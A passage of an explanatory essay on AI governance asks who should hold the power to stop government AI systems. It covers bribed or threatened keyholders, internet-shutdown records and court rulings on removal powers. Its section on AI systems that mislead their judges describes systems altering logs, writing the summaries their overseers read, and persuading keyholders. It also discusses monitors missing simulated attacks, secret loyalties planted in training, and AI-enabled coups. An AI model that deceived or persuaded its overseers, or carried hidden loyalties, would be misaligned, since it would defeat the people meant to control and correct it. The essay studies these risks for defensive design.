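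Once the commissioner's office learned of the failings, it carried out four extraordinary inspections within a year. It was independent and willing to act, but it had relied on MI5 to report them. The tribunal ruled that the warrants had been unlawful but declined to order MI5 to delete the data. An overseer could be just as reluctant to switch off an AI system that an agency used every day.

The United States had a similar problem with offshore oil. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, one agency both policed rig safety and collected the government's drilling income. The Interior Department later split those jobs. By the same logic, a department that uses an AI system's output shouldn't hold the only key to its off-switch. The MI5 case is another reason to keep a copy of the logs outside the department.

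### A foreign state with money or threats

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994. In that time he received more than $2 million and passed two polygraph tests. Screening will miss some bribed keyholders too, and a keyholder may need to betray the country only once. A keyholder who halted an air defence system during an attack could later claim to have been overcautious.

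Choosing keyholders from parliament doesn't remove the risk. *Spying on Parliamentarians* (Scott, 2024) describes Britain, Canada and Australia as apparent targets of hostile states that secretly try to influence their politics. Someone Boris Johnson nominated while he was prime minister got a seat in the House of Lords even though, according to reports Scott cites, the security agencies had warned against it.

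Threats may be harder to detect than bribes, since they leave no money to trace and the victim has a reason to keep quiet. Publishing keyholders' names lets citizens see who appointed them, but it gives foreign intelligence services a list of targets. ICANN publishes the names of the people who guard the internet's root key, which seems reasonable for a directory of internet addresses. For a military AI system, a state might name the judges and board members but keep the duty roster secret.

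A foreign state could also bypass the keyholders. Forethought expects that countries left out of an AI project would be more likely to steal its weights or attack it if they thought the project might come to dominate the world.

### An AI system that misleads the people who judge it

Keyholders usually learn what a system is doing from logs, alerts and summaries. A system that can alter these, or writes the summaries, can mislead even honest and careful keyholders. Separate monitoring is only a partial safeguard. In Anthropic's test, its monitoring failed to detect half of the simulated attacks.

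The system might also persuade the keyholders. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient and said so publicly. Google disagreed and fired him. LaMDA was far weaker than the models of 2026 and showed no sign of trying to recruit anyone. A keyholder who shared Lemoine's belief about a system might see shutting it down as harming a person and deleting its weights as killing one.

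The opinion essay *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a more mundane danger, which requires no deception. The people supposedly in charge of an AI system may receive more requests than they can examine, until "approval becomes a click".

An isolated keyholder, like the contact in Hastings-Woodhouse's pause procedure, would again provide partial protection, as long as they also avoid reading text the system has written.

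### Seizing power with fewer helpers

These routes become more dangerous if one of them leads to control of the whole country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the cooperation this used to require.

In the past, someone who wanted to take over a state needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep services running. Any of them could refuse, desert or warn others. If AI systems can do most of that work, a person attempting a takeover needs far fewer people. An AI system also obeys whomever its developers and operators train or instruct it to obey, so it may never refuse. The paper considers takeovers by heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies.

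Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a seizure easier:

- AI systems that replace staff in government or the army are openly loyal to the person at the top.
- Someone gives a system a secret loyalty during training. If that system then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have sole access to much stronger AI than anyone else, for example for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

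The risk of capture is probably the best argument for giving someone outside the chain of command the power to stop these systems. An ordinary coup needs the labour of thousands of people, each of whom can withhold it. With AI, much of that labour comes from a few data centres, and whoever can switch them off can withdraw it all at once. If everyone who holds the switch answers to the leader, the leader controls both the AI workforce and the means of stopping it.

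An outside keyholder has to act early, because a leader who commands the guards at the data centre can keep the keyholder out. A model's secret loyalty might also go unnoticed until a coup began. Davidson and colleagues therefore focus much of their work on earlier measures, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

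#### Objections to the argument

Software can't physically seize a parliament, so a coup will still need soldiers and police until armies have large numbers of robots. Armed forces buy new equipment slowly, so there is good reason to doubt that an AI-assisted military coup is close, although some past coups succeeded with quite small forces because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. The argument applies less to an elected leader who gradually disables the courts and the opposition, which takes surveillance, planning and paperwork more than troops.

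AI could also make coups harder. A model that refused every unlawful order would be a better check than a conscript who might obey out of fear, and rival agencies, companies and states would have their own AI to resist with. The danger is greatest if one group gets far ahead of the others and can retrain its models to stop refusing. Nobody is known to have attempted a coup using AI in this way, so all of this is a forecast.

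Other critics think AI systems taking power for themselves is the bigger danger, and that attention to human plotters distracts from it. One commenter in the paper's discussion thread on the forum LessWrong replied that the two dangers are linked, because people who use AI for a coup have to rely on it to seize power and can't easily have humans oversee it, which gives a misaligned system an opportunity to take power for itself. If that is right, the same off-switch would protect against both.

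### How governments use an off-switch they already hold

Many governments can already switch off the internet, and their record shows how officials use that power. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual report of the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. The group's reports counted 304 for 2024 and 289 for 2023. The figures include blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts.

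| Occasion | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. Outside India, where the law requires governments to publish their orders, the authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. When they gave a reason, it was usually national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. In March 2025 Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days, citing misinformation and pornography. The prime minister was due in court in a corruption case around that time, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

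Access Now campaigns against shutdowns, and some of its judgements about motive are disputable, but 313 shutdowns in a year are hard to explain as responses to genuine emergencies. Some governments cut off messaging apps or whole networks to stop pupils cheating in exams. Groups outside the government can also use the switch. In Myanmar, which had the most shutdowns (95), eight groups or authorities other than the ruling junta imposed 19 of them.

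In most of these cases, officials stopped something they should have left running. A government with an AI system that served it well would be tempted to do the opposite and keep the system running when it should be stopped. The cases are more useful as evidence of whether courts and review committees can restrain officials who control a switch.

#### Ten review orders in a cupboard, or none

In August 2019 the Indian government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir before it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the shutdown. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that such orders must be proportionate, limited in time, published and open to review, but it did not end the shutdown, according to Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns*. 4G mobile internet came back in February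 2021, after 550 days, according to Human Rights Watch's *India*.

India's Supreme Court set up a special committee in May 2020 to decide whether internet restrictions in Jammu and Kashmir were still necessary. Its members were two senior officials of the national government and the territory's top official, according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panel's orders on J&K internet curbs* (2024). In January 2024 the judges were still complaining that review orders "are not meant to be put in the cupboard". ThePrint's *Internet curb in J-K* (2024) reported that they ordered publication the next month, three years after 4G had returned, though the committee could keep its deliberations secret.

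India's ordinary review committees also consist of officials. Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* explains that the head of the national or state civil service leads a panel of three. According to Internet Freedom Foundation's *Revealed*, the state of Rajasthan admitted that its committee did not meet. The committee's members confirmed orders by passing the papers around.

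New rules in November 2024 limited each shutdown to 15 days and again required the government to publish its orders. SFLC.in's *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act* found that many later orders cited laws no longer in force, and that some in Assam ran "until further orders". On 20 July 2026 mobile internet went off in central Delhi while protesters marched on parliament. The Wire's *Telecom Companies Confirm Delhi Internet Shutdown Order, Government Yet to Publish It* (2026) reported that phone companies had received an order, but that nobody knew which authority had issued it. Without seeing the order, people could hardly challenge it in court or check that a committee had reviewed it.

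India's 65 shutdowns in 2025 were its fewest since 2017. The rules may have had some effect, but it's hard to tell because less unrest would also have led to fewer shutdowns.

Elsewhere, courts have mostly ruled after service returned. In 2025 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that Senegal's 2023 internet shutdowns were unlawful. Challenges are pending in Kenya, Tanzania and Kazakhstan. Bangladesh has proposed a law that would forbid shutdowns under any circumstances.

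India's duty to publish orders is weak because an unpublished order works just as well as a published one. For an AI system, a state could make recording a condition of any order to restart the system or widen its permissions. Staff would refuse to carry out the order until it appeared in a log that an outside body also held. An order to stop the system should take effect without waiting for the log.

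### Trump v. Slaughter and the independent board

In the United States, the FTC would once have been a fairly secure legal model for a board with an off-switch. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed Congress to protect members of such bodies from dismissal without good cause. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats Trump had fired, relied on it when she sued.

She lost on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled the precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who can remove them at will. Members of dozens of similar bodies have probably lost their protection too.

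The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that in a separate case on the same day, the Court held that the administration had fired a Federal Reserve governor without giving her a chance to argue her case.

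This is a serious problem for the project board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, whose members the president would nominate and whose decisions would bind the executive. A president who disliked a decision could now probably dismiss the members who voted for it. The ruling was about bodies that regulate private parties, and this board would supervise only the government's own project. That difference probably wouldn't protect the members, because deciding whether a military or intelligence system may run looks even more like executive power than suing a company does.

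#### Who is still hard to dismiss

Federal judges keep their posts for life. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) noted that Chief Justice Roberts named their courts among the offices that don't carry executive power. That makes a judge the American keyholder safest from dismissal, though courts have drawbacks in an emergency.

Congress could also set up its own inspectors. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but "may not foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress cannot give executive power to an officer it can remove. Its inspectors could therefore probably read the logs and raise the alarm, but not order a shutdown.

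The law is less settled for engineers. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials, and the dissenting judges asked what would become of protections for civil servants. A court might later strike down a law that protected a government engineer who stopped a system.

#### What terms and voting rules can still do

Fixed, staggered terms used to slow a leader's takeover of a board. If a board has five members and one seat falls vacant each year, a president will have appointed a majority by the third year and the whole board by the fifth. The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president may need two full terms to appoint four. Where the president can dismiss members at will, these terms set only the latest date a seat will become vacant. Countries with different constitutions can still use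 staggered terms.

The Congressional Research Service lists tools that Congress still has, including Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a requirement for more than a simple majority. Many boards reserve some seats for the minority party. If a five-member board reserved two, no decision requiring four votes could pass without at least one minority member. The rule should require four votes even when seats are empty. Otherwise a president could fire the two minority members and leave three allies to decide unanimously.

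If the system's permission to run expired unless the board renewed it, the president would gain less from firing many board members at once, because the system would switch off unless the Senate confirmed replacements in time. The president would still have a strong reason to nominate loyal people.

### Britain's triple lock

Adding a very senior keyholder can look like an obvious improvement. Britain's double lock on interception warrants becomes a *triple lock* when the warrant is to read the communications of a member of Parliament or of a devolved legislature, because the prime minister must also approve it.

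In April 2020 Boris Johnson went into hospital with Covid-19. To protect legislators, UK law required the prime minister to approve warrants to intercept their communications, but it had no provision for a deputy. While Johnson was incapacitated, nobody could approve such a warrant, however urgent.

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the prime minister name up to five senior ministers as deputies. A deputy can act only if the decision is urgent and the prime minister is incapacitated or can't reach secure communications. The minister who issues the warrant can't also act as the deputy. During the debates, the House of Lords considered narrowing the choice of deputies and the circumstances in which they could act, so that delegation would not become routine (Parallel Parliament, *Committee (2nd Day)*, 2023).

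The repair is incomplete. As Scott notes, the prime minister has no duty to name any deputies. A deputy's designation also ends when that minister leaves office, so a large reshuffle could leave no deputies. The government also rejected a proposal by Lord Anderson, who had reviewed the law, to let a deputy decide when the prime minister has a conflict of interest. If the agencies want to read the prime minister's own messages, the prime minister can still refuse. Anderson objected that the lock was never meant to give the prime minister "an effective veto over the interception of his own communications".

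If the third approval is missing, the surveillance doesn't happen, which is tolerable if the main fear is spying on legislators. If stopping an AI system required the same approval, the system would keep running whenever that approval was missing, and a prime minister who was misusing the system could block the stop. Requiring an extra approval for a restart does less harm, as long as the law names someone else to decide when an approver's own conduct is in question.

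### Making capture slower and easier to notice

If different branches of government choose the keyholders, anyone trying to capture the switch has to control more than one branch. For example, a president, a court and a legislature could each pick one of three keyholders. This helps little when one party controls all three branches, because loyalty to the same leader can then compromise all the keyholders at once. It is also hard to arrange in the United States, where the Constitution lets only the president, the courts and the heads of departments appoint executive officials.

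Drills can test honesty as well as speed. Some police forces offer their officers fake bribes to see whether they report them. A state could do the same with keyholders, or send them an order that looks authentic but is plainly unlawful. If a keyholder obeys the order, both the keyholder and the screening that approved them have failed. The leader's office shouldn't run these tests, because it would learn which keyholders will obey unlawful orders.

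A keyholder under threat needs a way to report it without the blackmailer noticing. Some burglar alarms have a *duress code*, which appears to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. A restart key could have one too. If a keyholder entered it under threat, the system would appear to accept the approval but not count it, and would warn the other keyholders. A keyholder who reports early that someone has approached them should be able to step aside for a deputy without losing the job, since people who expect dismissal tend to keep quiet.

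### Each outsider is another target

Every outsider who can stop a system is one more person for an enemy to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Suppose nine outsiders can each stop a system alone, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of coming under the control of an enemy who wants it off. The chance that an enemy controls at least one of them in a given year is about 17 percent. If two of the nine must agree, the chance that an enemy controls enough of them falls to about 1.3 percent. A leader who wanted to block every stop would still have to capture eight of the nine.

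These figures hold only if the captures are independent. A foreign service that finds a way to blackmail one judge will probably try it on the others, so the real advantage of requiring two is smaller. Waiting for a second outsider also takes time. The delay matters more when a model has started attacking other networks than when the danger is political misuse, which often lasts for weeks.

The equipment is another weakness. An intruder could use a remote off-switch in a judge's office to get into the data centre. Giving the judge only the legal right to order staff to stop the system avoids that risk, but the staff could ignore the order. The monitoring that outside switch-holders need would also be useful to anyone who captured them. Nguyen warns that the power to log every action and halt a system anywhere could itself become an instrument of domination, and he wants no single authority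 to control it.

People planning a coup would presumably target the outside keyholders first. Each keyholder would need secure communications, a deputy and perhaps protection for their family, which is a practical reason to keep the number small.
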